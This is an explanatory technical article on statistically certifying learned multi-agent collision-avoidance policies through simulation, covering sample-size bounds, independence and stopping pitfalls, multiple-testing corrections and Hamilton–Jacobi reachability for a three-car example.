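# Probabilistic verification of multi-agent collision avoidance for learned policies in simulation

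## What is being checked, and how does a simulation check work?

Collision avoidance is the problem of steering several vehicles, such as drones in a swarm, warehouse robots, aircraft or cars, through the same space without any two of them touching. The rule that maps what a vehicle observes to its next action is its *policy*. Engineers used to write these rules by hand, but today the policy is often a neural network that gets its behaviour from training, and nobody can check it by reading it. Probabilistic verification is one way to check such a policy, by running it in simulation from many randomly drawn starting situations, counting the collisions, and using statistics to bound how often they happen.

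The method predates its use on neural networks. Pallottino, Bicchi and Frazzoli's *Probabilistic verification of decentralized multi-agent control strategies* applied it to a hand-designed traffic rule for ten vehicles, because a formal proof that the rule always worked looked overwhelmingly complex. Such a proof is even harder for learned policies, since a network has no design document from which to start.

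### Three cars that can only steer

A small example carries most of the vocabulary. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, consider three cars on an open plane. Car i has a position (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a heading θᵢ. It drives at a constant speed v, and its only control is the rate uᵢ at which it turns:

ẋᵢ = v cos θᵢ,  ẏᵢ = v sin θᵢ,  θ̇ᵢ = uᵢ  (i = 1, 2, 3)

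The dots denote rates of change. The speed is 0.6 metres per second and the turn rate lies between −1.1 and 1.1 radians per second, so a car at full lock drives a circle of about 0.55 metres in radius. No car can brake. Three numbers describe each car, and the nine numbers together form the *joint state*. (If speeds could vary, they would belong to the joint state as well.)

Two cars collide when the distance between them is 0.25 metres or less. Write d₁₂, d₁₃ and d₂₃ for the three pairwise distances. The clearance at any moment is

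l = min(d₁₂, d₁₃, d₂₃) − 0.25

and the number that matters for a whole run is J, the lowest value that l takes at any time during it. If J is zero or below, the run contains a collision, however brief, and whichever pair was involved.

A run needs an end point, called the *time horizon*. *DeepReach* introduced a version of the three-vehicle problem in which one vehicle pursues the other two; in the version here, all three try to stay apart. *Exact Imposition of Safety Boundary Conditions in Neural Reachable Tubes* (2024) uses the same speed, turn rate and collision distance, and sets the horizon at one second. With such a short horizon, two vehicles that start 1.5 metres apart and drive straight at each other close the gap by only 1.2 metres. They finish 0.3 metres apart, still facing each other, and the run counts as free of collision.

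### From a starting state to a bound

A simulation runs in *closed loop* when each action changes the state on which the policies act next. If car 1 swerves left, for example, cars 2 and 3 may steer differently a moment later because the joint state has changed. A *rollout* is one such simulated trajectory, from a starting state to the horizon.

1. Fix the policy. The result holds for this version of the network only, and any further training calls for a new test.
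2. Choose a *starting distribution*, the probability distribution over joint states from which the test begins. A common choice is to draw all nine numbers uniformly within set ranges and throw away draws in which two cars already overlap.
3. Draw one starting state and simulate it in closed loop up to the horizon.
4. Compute J and record a collision or none.
5. Repeat with fresh, independent draws until there are N rollouts, of which k ended in a collision.
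6. Infer from N and k an upper limit on the collision probability.

The last step is statistical. In one test, Lin and Bansal ran 3,684,118 rollouts of the three cars from starting states that a learned network had marked as safe, and 731 ended in a collision, a rate of about 0.020%. Another sample would have given a different count, so the true rate could be somewhat higher. The inferred limit allows for this: with 90% confidence, at most 0.021% of those starting states lead to a collision. A statement of this form is called a *certificate*. The limit, here 0.00021, is the *violation bound*, ε. The *confidence parameter*, β, is the maximum probability that an unlucky sample makes the stated bound false, here 0.1. The next section explains how N, k, ε and β depend on one another.

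The three-car model is deterministic once a run begins, so the same joint state under the same policy always gives the same trajectory. Under a given policy, each starting state therefore either always leads to a collision or never does. The "collision probability" is the share of starting states that lead to one, weighted by how likely each state is under the starting distribution, so it depends on how the tester draws them.

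The count also mixes unavoidable collisions with ones that a better policy would have avoided. If two cars start 0.26 metres apart and facing each other, no steering can prevent a collision, so the crash is not evidence against the policy. To judge the policy alone, a tester has to identify the states where a collision is unavoidable and exclude them from the starting distribution.

Larger checks follow the same pattern. *Safe and Efficient Social Navigation through Explainable Safety Regions* (2025) simulated a group of 20 small wheeled robots 10,000 times, with each run lasting 2,000 steps of 0.1 seconds, or 200 simulated seconds. The parameters of the robots' navigation behaviour varied from run to run, so a tester can randomise more than positions and headings.

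### How a policy is learned, and why training guarantees nothing

A learned policy can be trained to copy an existing planner. *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies* (Dong, Omidshafiei and Everett, 2024) uses networks trained to imitate Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles, an algorithm in which each agent chooses a velocity that avoids its neighbours, assuming they will also act to avoid it. Such a network runs fast but only approximates the planner, and any guarantee the planner had does not apply to it.

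Reinforcement learning doesn't need a planner to copy. The network acts in simulation, and training strengthens behaviour that earns reward and penalises collisions. How safe the resulting policy is depends on how the designer weighs those penalties against progress. In *Safe Multi-Agent Navigation via Constrained HJB-Informed Learning*, Wang, Shu and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier methods of this kind for setting the weights by rules of thumb, which tends to make the agents overcautious in dense surroundings.

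The three cars usually get their policy instead from a *value function*, which is positive at joint states where the cars can still avoid a collision and zero or negative where they cannot. Computing this function exactly is infeasible with nine variables, so a network learns an approximation. The policy then picks the steering that makes the value rise fastest. Since steering affects only the headings, each car turns as sharply as it can, to the left if the value increases with its heading and to the right if it decreases.

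All of this depends on how accurate the approximation is. In *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, Lin and Bansal (2022) trained such a network for the three cars, drew starting states from the region where its value was positive, and plotted the smallest distance between vehicles in each rollout. Some rollouts ended in collisions. A slight overestimate can make an unsafe state's value positive, so that the state is labelled safe, and ordinary training penalises overestimates and underestimates equally.

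*ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this in closed loop. The three cars drive straight ahead until the learned value falls to zero or below, when the network's steering takes over. With no network, 15.5% of the rollouts ended in a collision. A network trained by the method of *DeepReach* (2020) reduced the rate only to 12.6%. Training that pushes errors towards the cautious side reduced it to 4.2%, although both networks took over the steering equally often, on about 5% of the steps. Some of the remaining collisions may have been unavoidable, because the researchers did not verify that the starting states were safe and had no exact solution for the nine-variable problem to compare with.

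### Proof, statistics and the search for one failure

A certificate from sampling is weaker than a proof of collision avoidance, which covers every joint state in some region, including those no simulation visited. The classical way to prove collision avoidance for the three cars would be to compute the exact value function on a grid. With 101 grid points per variable, a single car needs about a million cells and three cars need about 10¹⁸. According to Lin and Bansal, grid methods become impractical beyond about five variables.

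Other proofs analyze the network itself. Dong and colleagues compute, for a pair of agents, a region guaranteed to contain every relative position from which their policies would steer them into a collision at the next step. If that region lies entirely inside the set of positions that already count as collisions, agents that are not in collision at the start will never collide. For two networks that imitate Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles, the computation took 11 seconds. The method requires full access to the network's weights, a restricted type of network, and linear equations of motion. The equations for the three steering cars are not linear because they contain sines and cosines.

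Proof methods can fail on safe policies, so a failed proof does not show that a collision exists. In an example from Dong and colleagues, one agent can pass a stationary agent on either side. An older technique tracks all possible positions forward in time and encloses them in one convex shape. It cannot verify this system because a convex shape that contains both routes also covers the obstacle between them. None of the simulated rollouts touched the obstacle, and the newer method proved the system safe.

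*Falsification* aims only to find a single run that ends in failure. A falsifier for the three cars would search for a starting state with J at or below zero, using the clearance of each rollout to decide where to look next. Finding one disproves the claim that the policy never collides, but it doesn't give a collision rate. Because the search is deliberately steered toward collisions, the share of its runs that collide can't be used to estimate the share under the starting distribution. The search also tends to settle on one failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, and leave the others unexplored (*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, 2024).

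Statistical verification and falsification both treat the policy as a black box, so neither needs to look inside the network. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) consider this often the only feasible option for large, complex systems. (They use "verification" only for proofs and call the rest "validation", but much of the work on collision avoidance does not follow that usage.) Unlike falsification, statistical verification estimates how often the policy fails, but it gives up certainty about any particular state. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) compares a bounding method with a sampling method for learned safety certificates. It finds that sampling scales to larger systems, but the theorem for the sampling method does not rule out that a set of violating states exists.

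Suppose that exactly one starting state in 100,000 leads to a collision. It is then impossible to prove that collisions never happen, and a good falsifier may find the bad state within minutes. A statistical test may still correctly certify that the collision probability is at most one in 10,000. These results are consistent because the certificate only limits how likely a collision is and does not rule one out.

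### Safety and liveness

The check so far covers only whether the vehicles touch. Never touching is a *safety* property, which *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) defines as something bad never happening. A *liveness* property requires that something good eventually happens, in this case that the vehicles reach their goals. A collision test cannot check this, since a fleet of robots that stays parked will pass however long the test runs. The three cars cannot park, but they have no goals either, so they could also pass by driving in separate circles forever.

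Real policies can fail in this way without being designed to. Wang and colleagues tested an earlier learned policy with four agents and four obstacles in a square two metres wide. In one of the three layouts, an agent hit an obstacle. In each of the other two, an agent deadlocked, which would have counted as a success if they had checked only for collisions. They therefore report both the share of agents that avoid all collisions and the share that avoid all collisions and also arrive. According to *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2025), designers usually treat safety as a hard constraint and liveness as a soft one, but deadlocks are common enough in tight spaces such as doorways and crossings to make liveness critical.

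Liveness is also harder to test. A finite recording can show a collision, but a vehicle that has not arrived by the end might still do so later, and Corso and colleagues note that no concrete counterexample can show that a liveness property fails. Testers usually deal with this by setting a deadline. Pallottino and colleagues counted a run as a success if the last of their ten vehicles reached its goal within a fixed time, which they chose by experiment. Without other traffic, the last vehicle would have needed about 520 time units on average. In preliminary runs, the share of arrivals hardly changed once the limit passed 1,600, so they set a generous limit of 4,000, and all 27,000 runs of the main test finished in time. With a deadline, testers can count arrival as a yes-or-no outcome, just as they count collisions, but the certificate then covers only arrival by that deadline.

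## How many collision-free runs support a given claim?

Pallottino and colleagues ran their ten-vehicle test 27,000 times without a failure. They concluded, with 99% confidence, that their traffic rule fails in at most 1% of runs. A different formula applied to the same runs gives a bound almost sixty times lower, 0.017%, at the same confidence.

Pallottino, Scordio and colleagues set out the rule in full in *Decentralized cooperative policy for conflict resolution in multi-vehicle systems* and call it the Generalized Roundabout Policy. The vehicles move at constant speed and cannot stop. Each one reserves a disc that contains the circle it would drive if it turned right as sharply as it can, so it can hold the disc still at any moment by circling inside it. When another disc blocks the way, the vehicle rolls its own disc around the other disc, always in the same direction. Pallottino and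 colleagues proved that the discs never overlap, and so the vehicles never collide, for any number of vehicles, provided that the discs do not overlap at the start.

In *Probabilistic verification of a decentralized policy for conflict resolution in multi-agent systems*, Pallottino, Scordio and colleagues (2006) used random runs to test whether vehicles reach their goals, which was much harder to prove than collision avoidance. They conjectured that all vehicles arrive if the goals meet a "sparsity condition", which limits how many goal discs may have their centres inside a circle of a given size. They proved that if the goals break this condition, some vehicles will circle forever from certain starting positions. For two vehicles only, they also proved that meeting the condition guarantees arrival. For ten vehicles, they drew starts and goals uniformly in an area of 800 by 700 units, discarded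 draws that broke the condition or had overlapping discs at the start, and simulated the rest. A failure in this test means that a vehicle missed the deadline, not that vehicles collided.

Pallottino and colleagues also tested goals that break the condition. For some combinations of vehicle number and disc size, at least 95% of all configurations satisfy it. They ran more than 20,000 simulations in the remaining 5%, and every vehicle arrived in 96.433% of them. Crowded goals can therefore cause endless circling, but usually do not. They combine the two results as 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.96433 × 0.05 and report the total as 99.8%, but the sum is 98.9%.

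### Where the 27,000 comes from

Let p be the true probability that a run fails. If k of N runs fail, the observed failure rate k/N estimates p, and the Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality bounds the probability that the two differ by more than a given amount.

The derivation is short. For any t > 0, k/N exceeds p by at least ε exactly when e^(t(k − Np)) is at least e^(tNε). A non-negative quantity with average a reaches a level c with probability at most a/c (Markov's inequality), so the probability of such an excess is at most e^(−tNε) times the average of e^(t(k − Np)). Because the runs are independent, this average is a product of N equal factors, one for each run, and Hoeffding showed that each factor is at most e^(t²/8). The whole expression is then at most e^(N(t²/8 − tε)), which is smallest at t = 4ε:

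P(k/N − p ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2Nε²)

The same limit holds for errors in the other direction, so the probability of an error of ε or more either way is at most 2e^(−2Nε²). Requiring this to be no larger than β and solving for N gives

N ≥ ln(2/β) / (2ε²)

With ε = β = 0.01, the formula requires 26,492 runs, which explains the 27,000. Here ε is a margin on either side of the observed failure rate, which was zero, so the failure probability is at most 1%.

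Because the margin is squared in the denominator, small margins require very many runs. A margin of 0.01% at the same confidence takes about 265 million. The number is this large because the formula has to hold for every p, including p = ½, where the count varies most. The variance of k/N is p(1 − p)/N, so when failures are rare the observed rate varies much less than the formula allows for.

### The exact bound

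The Clopper–Pearson bound, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1934, uses the actual distribution of the count. If each run fails independently with probability p, then k follows the binomial distribution. The upper bound ε is the value of p at which a count of k or lower would have probability exactly β:

Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(N, j) εʲ (1 − ε)^(N−j) = β

C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the N runs fail. The bound is false only if it falls below the true p. This happens only when the observed number of failures is so low that, under the true p, the probability of seeing that many or fewer is less than β. The bound is therefore false in less than a fraction β of tests.

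Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, compare the Hoeffding formula with the exact method. To estimate a probability to within one percentage point at 95% confidence, the Hoeffding formula requires 18,445 runs. The exact method requires 9,701 in the worst case, and fewer when p is close to 0 or 1. They recommend the exact method and advise against using the Hoeffding formula for probabilities at all. The gap is wider for rare collisions. For the three steering cars, the exact upper bound is 0.021% at 90% confidence, while the one-sided Hoeffding formula gives 0.076% for the same rollouts.

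The textbook interval based on the normal distribution is worse than either for this purpose. With k collisions in N runs, its width is proportional to the square root of (k/N)(1 − k/N), which is zero when k is zero. The interval would therefore contain only a collision probability of zero after just ten collision-free runs.

When k = 0, only one term of the sum remains, and the equation becomes (1 − ε)^N = β. Solving it in both directions gives the zero-failure rule:

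ε = 1 − β^(1/N)  and  N ≥ ln(1/β) / (−ln(1 − ε))

For 27,000 collision-free runs and β = 0.01, ε is 0.00017, or 0.017%. Pallottino and colleagues stated 1%, which 459 collision-free runs would have been enough to support.

| Largest failure probability ε | 90% confidence (β = 0.1) | 95% (β = 0.05) | 99% (β = 0.01) | 99.9999% (β = 10⁻⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 | 270 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 | 1,375 |
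| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 13,809 |
| 0.01% | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 138,149 |
| 0.001% | 230,258 | 299,572 | 460,515 | 1,381,545 |

*Clean runs needed, with no failure among them.*

For small ε, −ln(1 − ε) is nearly ε, so N is close to ln(1/β)/ε. Making ε ten times smaller therefore takes about ten times as many runs, while raising the confidence from 99% to 99.9999% takes only three times as many. At 95% confidence, ln(1/β) is almost exactly 3, so N collision-free runs support an upper bound of about 3/N on the collision probability.

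Each failure increases the number of runs needed to support a claim. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for testing black-box learned policies, lists how many runs it takes to certify a failure rate of at most 5% at 90% confidence. It takes 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one, and 105 with two. A test with 100 failures needs 2,275 runs, an observed failure rate of 4.4%. The closer the true rate is to the limit, the more runs it takes to show that it is below the limit, and a policy whose true rate equals the limit will usually never pass.

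Current papers on collision avoidance often report far fewer runs than strong claims would need. For example, *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline* (2026) reports 100 trials of a scenario with three other agents in a queue, all successful. By the zero-failure rule, 100 runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 3.0% at 95% confidence, or 4.5% at 99%.

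Other evaluations have enough runs but use a formula that gives a much looser bound than the runs support. In *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) trained several agents together and tested how often each met its objective. In a two-player pursuit game, one agent's objective was to avoid collisions throughout, and its success rate was 1.000 over 1,000 new rollouts per training seed. Their 95% Hoeffding interval has a lower limit of 0.957, which allows a failure rate of up to 4.3%. For 1,000 collision-free rollouts, the exact two-sided interval at the same confidence level allows only up to 0.37%.

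### What ε and β refer to

A certificate contains two probabilities, one inside the other. *Certified Stochastic Control via Covariance Steering with Pick-to-Learn* (2026) writes them as an inner and an outer layer:

P_test( P_run(collision) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − β

The inner probability is the collision probability p, the chance that a new run has a collision when its starting state is drawn from the same distribution. It is fixed, but the tester does not know it. The outer probability is over the N runs drawn for the test. Another N runs might give a different collision count and a different ε, and the resulting ε would be correct in at least a fraction 1 − β of such repetitions.

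The 99% confidence describes how reliable the procedure is. If a laboratory tested many policies this way and published every bound, it could expect no more than about one in a hundred to be false. The 99% is not the share of runs that are safe. It is also not the probability that this particular bound is true, at least in the classical statistics behind these formulas, because the bound is either true or false once the 27,000 runs are in.

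From the same 27,000 clean runs, a tester can claim a failure rate of at most 0.0085% with 90% confidence, 0.017% with 99%, or 0.051% with 99.9999%. A bound is therefore hard to interpret without its β. A very misleading clean result is unlikely, because if the true rate were 0.051%, fewer than one in 900,000 tests of this size would come out clean. A tester cannot tell from these figures which starting states lead to a failure, or how bad the failures are.

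### Why more vehicles do not need more runs

Neither formula contains the number of vehicles. In the roundabout test, each draw contained the start and goal positions and headings of ten vehicles, 60 numbers in all, and every run still ended in a single yes or no. The binomial distribution of k depends only on N and p, whether p comes from nine dimensions or 60 and whatever the shape of the region of bad starting states. Pallottino and colleagues note that the number of runs depends neither on the size of the space nor on the distribution over it. By contrast, each added variable multiplies the number of points in a grid.

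The result covers only the average collision probability, p, over the starting distribution, and it does not carry over from one group size to another. Adding an eleventh vehicle to a group of ten creates a new starting distribution with its own p, which will often be higher because the number of pairs that could collide rises from 45 to 55. Pallottino and colleagues fixed the number of vehicles at ten and the safety distance at 18 because they considered an exhaustive test over wide ranges of all the variables intractable.

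Each run also takes more computation as the number of vehicles grows, because the simulator has more vehicles to move. In a crowded area, a tester who draws starting positions at random must also discard more draws because vehicles already overlap.

### When the same starting state can end either way

In the three-car model, the starting state determines the outcome. When the simulation includes wind, sensor noise or policies that choose at random, each starting state x instead has its own collision risk q(x), the probability that a run from x ends in a collision. The overall collision probability p is the average of q(x) over the starting distribution. One run from each of N independent starting states is enough to bound p, and all the formulas above apply unchanged.

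A tester may also want to know what share of the starting states have a collision risk above some limit r. Counting collisions in single runs does not measure this share directly. Suppose every starting state has a 1% risk under one policy, while under another, 1% of the starting states always end in a collision and the rest never do. With one run per starting state, the number of collisions has the same distribution for both policies, however many runs the tester makes.

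The average risk p still limits the share, through Markov's inequality. If a share s of the starting states has a risk above r, these states contribute at least s × r to p, so s is at most p/r. If p is at most 0.017%, then at most 0.17% of starting states have a risk above 10%, and at most 1.7% have a risk above 1%.

The other way is to run the simulation several times from each starting state. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for policies that face many tasks, where a task is a whole environment, including its starting conditions. The method samples tasks, runs the policy many times on each, and computes an exact lower bound on each task's success rate. Some of these bounds will be false by chance, and the paper's theorem accounts for this when it converts the number of tasks that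 passed into a bound on the share of all tasks where the policy performs poorly.

Suppose a tester treats each starting state as a task and allows each individual bound an error probability of 0.0001, as Schnitzer and colleagues do in their experiments. It then takes 917 clean runs to show that one starting state has a risk of at most 1%. For 200 starting states, that is 183,400 runs. If all of them are clean, the theorem guarantees only that, at 99% confidence, no more than about 7% of starting states have a risk above 1%. If the tester instead used each of the 183,400 runs on a different starting state and all were clean, Markov's inequality would lower that figure to 0.25%.

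Repeated runs from each starting state are worth the extra computation when failures occur and are spread evenly across starting states. If every starting state has a risk of 0.5%, then p is also 0.5%, and the best bound Markov's inequality can give is that at most half of the starting states have a risk above 1%. Enough repeated runs from enough starting states can show that hardly any have a risk that high.

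### Runs that are not independent

All of these bounds assume that the runs are independent and come from the same distribution. GS and colleagues explain that, in practice, this requires a fresh starting state and fresh noise for every run, and a full reset of the simulator so that nothing carries over.

The easiest way to violate the independence assumption is to count repeated runs as new ones. Suppose a tester draws 100 starting states for the three deterministic cars and simulates each one 270 times. Of the 27,000 collision-free runs, 26,900 are copies. The 100 distinct runs support an upper bound of 4.5% on the collision probability at 99% confidence, not the 0.017% that 27,000 independent runs would support. Noise would make the copies differ, but it would not make them independent. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that several runs from one task give that task too much weight when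 the aim is to predict a single new run. The ten vehicles in one run also can't be counted as ten independent runs, because each reacts to the others.

Continuous traffic simulations have a similar problem. In *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026), a vehicle that collides or reaches its goal reappears elsewhere on the map while the others drive on. The paper measures safety in collisions per kilometre and counts a collision between two vehicles twice. This is a reasonable way to compare policies, but a tester cannot use the collisions and kilometres as k and N in the binomial formula, because one traffic jam may cause several collisions. To get a certificate from such a simulator, the tester could treat each fixed-length simulation as one run, record whether it contained any collision, and start the next from a fresh state.

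### Stopping when the result looks good

The formulas also assume that the tester fixed N in advance. If the tester instead checks the count during testing and stops as soon as the bound is low enough, each check gives an unsafe policy another chance to pass by luck.

GS and colleagues suggest that testers could save effort by adding runs only while certification still looks feasible. A tester who followed this advice with the run counts listed in *CORE-RL* would accept the policy after 45 runs without failure, 77 with one failure, or 105 with two. Each rule alone would pass a policy with a true failure rate just above 5% at most 10% of the time, but the three together would pass it 17.6% of the time, and adding a fourth check would raise that figure further.

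Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) prove in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* that if a tester recomputes a standard Hoeffding or Clopper–Pearson interval after every run and never stops, then for some true probabilities the interval is certain to be wrong at some point. They found that six earlier methods for checking systems with unknown probabilities have this flaw, which invalidates the methods' correctness proofs. Verification software has it too. Of the ten tools in Budde and colleagues' survey that accept a target precision and set the number of runs automatically, only two used a sound method by default. *AnyRank* (2026), which ranks robot policies by repeated trials, connects the same effect to p-hacking, the practice of searching through data until something looks significant.

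The tester can fix this by dividing β among the looks, with β₁ for the first, β₂ for the second and so on. If these shares total at most β, the probability that any of the bounds is false is also at most β. In the example above, splitting the 10% equally among three looks would raise the number of clean runs required at the first look from 45 to 67.

The number of looks can also be unlimited. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing explanations of how neural networks work, assigns an error probability of 6β/(π²n²) to the look after run n. The sum of 1/n² over all n is π²/6, so the total is exactly β, and the tester may stop at any time. At 27,000 runs and 99% confidence, this increases the Hoeffding margin from 0.99% to 2.2%.

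Splitting β in this way treats each look as a new experiment, although successive looks share most of their data. *Confidence sequences*, bounds that hold simultaneously at every sample size, can exploit this overlap. With these and other improvements, Kueffner and colleagues needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best method for their type of problem. Early stopping, done properly, can also require fewer runs than a fixed N. In *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), sequential tests that compared robot policies needed 25% to 35% fewer trials, which saved about 500 to 700 simulations.

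### Picking the best of many policies

Training usually produces several policies. Suppose a developer has 100 candidates, each with a true collision rate just above 1%, and gives each its own test of 459 runs. Each candidate has slightly less than a 1% chance of completing its test without a collision, but the chance that at least one of the 100 does so is 63%. The developer will want to publish that candidate, with a certificate that its collision rate is at most 1% at 99% confidence.

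The *union bound* corrects for this. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If each of M certificates is false with probability at most β/M, then the probability that any of them is false is at most β, and the developer may choose among them freely. Statisticians call this the Bonferroni correction. The number of runs needed per candidate grows only with the logarithm of M. For the 100 candidates, β/M is 0.0001, so each needs 917 clean runs instead of 459.

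The union bound does not require the events to be independent, so the developer can test all candidates on the same starting states. The bound also covers several claims about one policy. Adalat and colleagues use it to check all their agents' objectives on the same rollouts. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) splits its error probability equally between two measures of performance.

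Correcting for multiple bounds can change whether a policy passes. GS and colleagues tested a simulated car that had to reach a goal without violating safety limits too often. They required 90% confidence that the failure rate was at most 5%. One policy failed in 4.60% of 10,000 runs. Taken alone, this result gives an upper bound of 4.88%, so the policy would pass. But they were testing it under nine combinations of sensor and motor noise and wanted all nine bounds to hold together, so they allowed each bound a ninth of the 10% chance of error. This raised the bound to 5.10%, and the policy did not pass.

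The union bound works only if the list of candidates is complete before testing begins. If a developer studies the failures, retrains the network and tests it again on the same starting states, the new policy depends on the test data, and no fixed M accounts for that. The simplest solution is to use separate runs for selection and certification. Adalat and colleagues chose their best learner and agent from a first round of 1,000 runs per training seed, then estimated the success rate from 1,000 new runs. Because the new runs played no part in the choice, a certificate based on them needs no correction for selection. *Certified Stochastic Control via Covariance Steering with Pick-to-Learn* can design and certify a policy with the same simulations, but methods that do this need a special theorem that limits how much the policy can depend on the sample.

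## From which starting states is a learned policy safe?

To know which starting states to avoid, an operator needs a *safe set*, a set of joint states from which the tester claims that the policy avoids collisions. A bound on the average collision probability does not distinguish between starting states. Another controller can take over from the learned policy outside the safe set. For the three steering cars, one candidate is the set of all joint states where the learned value function is positive. Some of these states lead to collisions, so a tester has to check the set and shrink it.

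### The best clearance that any steering can achieve

*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*, a branch of control theory, gives the exact safe set. The lowest clearance during a run, J, depends on how the cars steer. The exact value function V(x, t) is the highest J that any steering can achieve from joint state x between time t and the horizon T. If V(x, 0) is zero or below, every way of steering from x ends in a collision. Researchers call the set of these states the *backward reachable tube*.

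Take two of the cars, facing each other at a distance D, with the third far away. Their best option is for both to turn left at full lock (or both right). Each then drives along a circle of radius r = 0.545 metres, and the smallest distance between them is

2(√(D²/4 + r²) − r)

At D = 1 metre, the formula gives 0.39 metres, so V is 0.39 − 0.25 = 0.14. If the same two cars drove straight on, they would collide within a second. The formula gives 0.25 metres at D = 0.78 metres, and cars that start facing each other from a smaller D collide whatever they do.

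With three cars at arbitrary headings there is no such formula, and a solver has to compute V backwards in time. At the horizon no time remains, so V equals the current clearance l. One short step Δt earlier, the value is

V(x, t) = min( l(x), max_u V(x′, t + Δt) )

Here u stands for the three turn rates, and x′ is the joint state they lead to after Δt. The maximum selects the best steering, and the minimum keeps the clearance at x if the cars never get closer than that later on. Repeating the step back to time zero gives the value for the whole run. As Δt shrinks, the rule becomes a differential equation:

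min( ∂V/∂t + H, l − V ) = 0,  with V(x, T) = l(x)

H = Σᵢ ( v cos θᵢ ∂V/∂xᵢ + v sin θᵢ ∂V/∂yᵢ + 1.1 |∂V/∂θᵢ| )

H is the fastest rate at which steering can raise V, with each car steering as sharply as it can. V equals l if the cars are at their closest now, and stays constant along the best trajectory if the closest approach is still to come.

The usual solver stores V on a grid. At four bytes per cell, the roughly 10¹⁸ cells for three cars would fill more than four million terabytes. With ten points per variable, the grid would have only a billion cells, but neighbouring headings would be 36 degrees apart. According to *DeepReach*, numerical errors quickly accumulated in attempts to handle even seven variables with very coarse grids.

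The maximum over u means that a single controller, which knows all nine numbers, chooses the turn rates of all three cars together. A state therefore counts as safe if the three cars can avoid a collision by cooperating, but it may be unsafe if one of them does something else. In the pursuit version from *DeepReach*, V is instead the best clearance that the two evaders can guarantee against the worst possible pursuer.

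### Learning the value function from its own equation

*DeepReach* replaces the grid with a neural network that maps a joint state and a time to a value. A grid solver cannot compute correct values to train on for a problem this size, so training uses the differential equation instead. It samples random states and times, measures how far the network's output is from satisfying the equation (the *residual*), and adjusts the weights to reduce it.

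A second training term penalises any difference between the network's value and the clearance l at the horizon. Without it, the network could satisfy the equation perfectly by outputting the same very low number everywhere, because all derivatives would then be zero. Training therefore fits the horizon first and then gradually extends to earlier times.

Both the equation and the policy use the derivatives of V. Many networks are piecewise linear, so their derivatives jump from one constant to another. *DeepReach* uses a network with sine functions, whose derivatives are smooth. In a test with two vehicles, where an exact solution exists, this network misclassified 0.43% of the volume as safe or unsafe, and networks with other common functions had errors about ten times as large. Training for three vehicles took 20 hours, and there was no exact solution to compare the result with.

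Training can make the residual small at the sampled points, but the learned function equals the true one only if the residual is zero everywhere. Givens and colleagues trace the dangerous overestimates to a positive residual, which pushes the learned value above the true one. The problem gets worse when one network has to cover many situations. Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, point out that when a network takes the obstacle layout as an extra input, rare layouts can produce falsely safe states without warning. Like Givens and colleagues, they train their network to err on the cautious side, but a tester still needs rollouts to find out how many falsely safe states remain.

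### Raising the cut-off until a fresh batch is clean

A network can put the boundary between safe and unsafe in the wrong place and still rank states sensibly, with the dangerous ones low and the safe ones high. In 2022, Lin and Bansal used this to repair the safe set without retraining. They keep only the states whose learned value lies above some cut-off c, which need not be zero. If c were the highest learned value of any state from which the policy collides, the remaining set would contain no collisions at all. Finding that number exactly would mean searching the whole nine-dimensional space, so they estimate it by sampling:

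1. Start with no cut-off (c = −∞), so that the first batch comes from the whole state space.
2. Draw N joint states, uniformly and independently, from those with a learned value above c.
3. Simulate each one up to the horizon with the learned policy and compute J.
4. If any run collides, raise c to the highest learned value among the colliding starting states, and go back to step 2 for a new batch.
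5. If no run collides, stop. The safe set consists of all states with a learned value above c.

Suppose the first batch contains collisions from many states, and the highest learned value among those states is 0.08. The second batch then comes only from states with values above 0.08. If a run in that batch starts from a state with value 0.11 and ends in a collision, the third batch comes from states above 0.11. The tester also limits the number of rounds, and if every batch within that limit contains a collision, the theorem gives no certificate. Lin and Bansal report that three or four rounds are usually enough.

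A run without a collision proves that V is positive at its starting state, because V is the best result over all ways of steering, including the policy's. A collision in step 4 does not prove that every way of steering would have failed, so the method may discard states that a better policy could handle. An upper bound on the share of states in the set from which the policy collides also limits the share from which no steering can avoid a collision.

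Lin and Bansal first tried the method on a single car avoiding a fixed circle, a problem small enough to solve on a grid. When they deliberately undertrained a network, with 8,000 rounds instead of 100,000, the cut-off rose to 0.3728. For a properly trained network, it was −0.0016. The negative value means this network was slightly too cautious, so the method enlarged its safe set a little.

The undertrained network made most of its dangerous errors near one heading, but a single cut-off removes states at every heading. Lin and Bansal therefore trained a second network to predict where rollouts fail, used its output to divide the state space into ten regions, and ran the algorithm separately in each. This increased the certified volume by 35%. However, guaranteeing that all ten certificates hold at once requires a union bound, and the extra rollouts require more computation.

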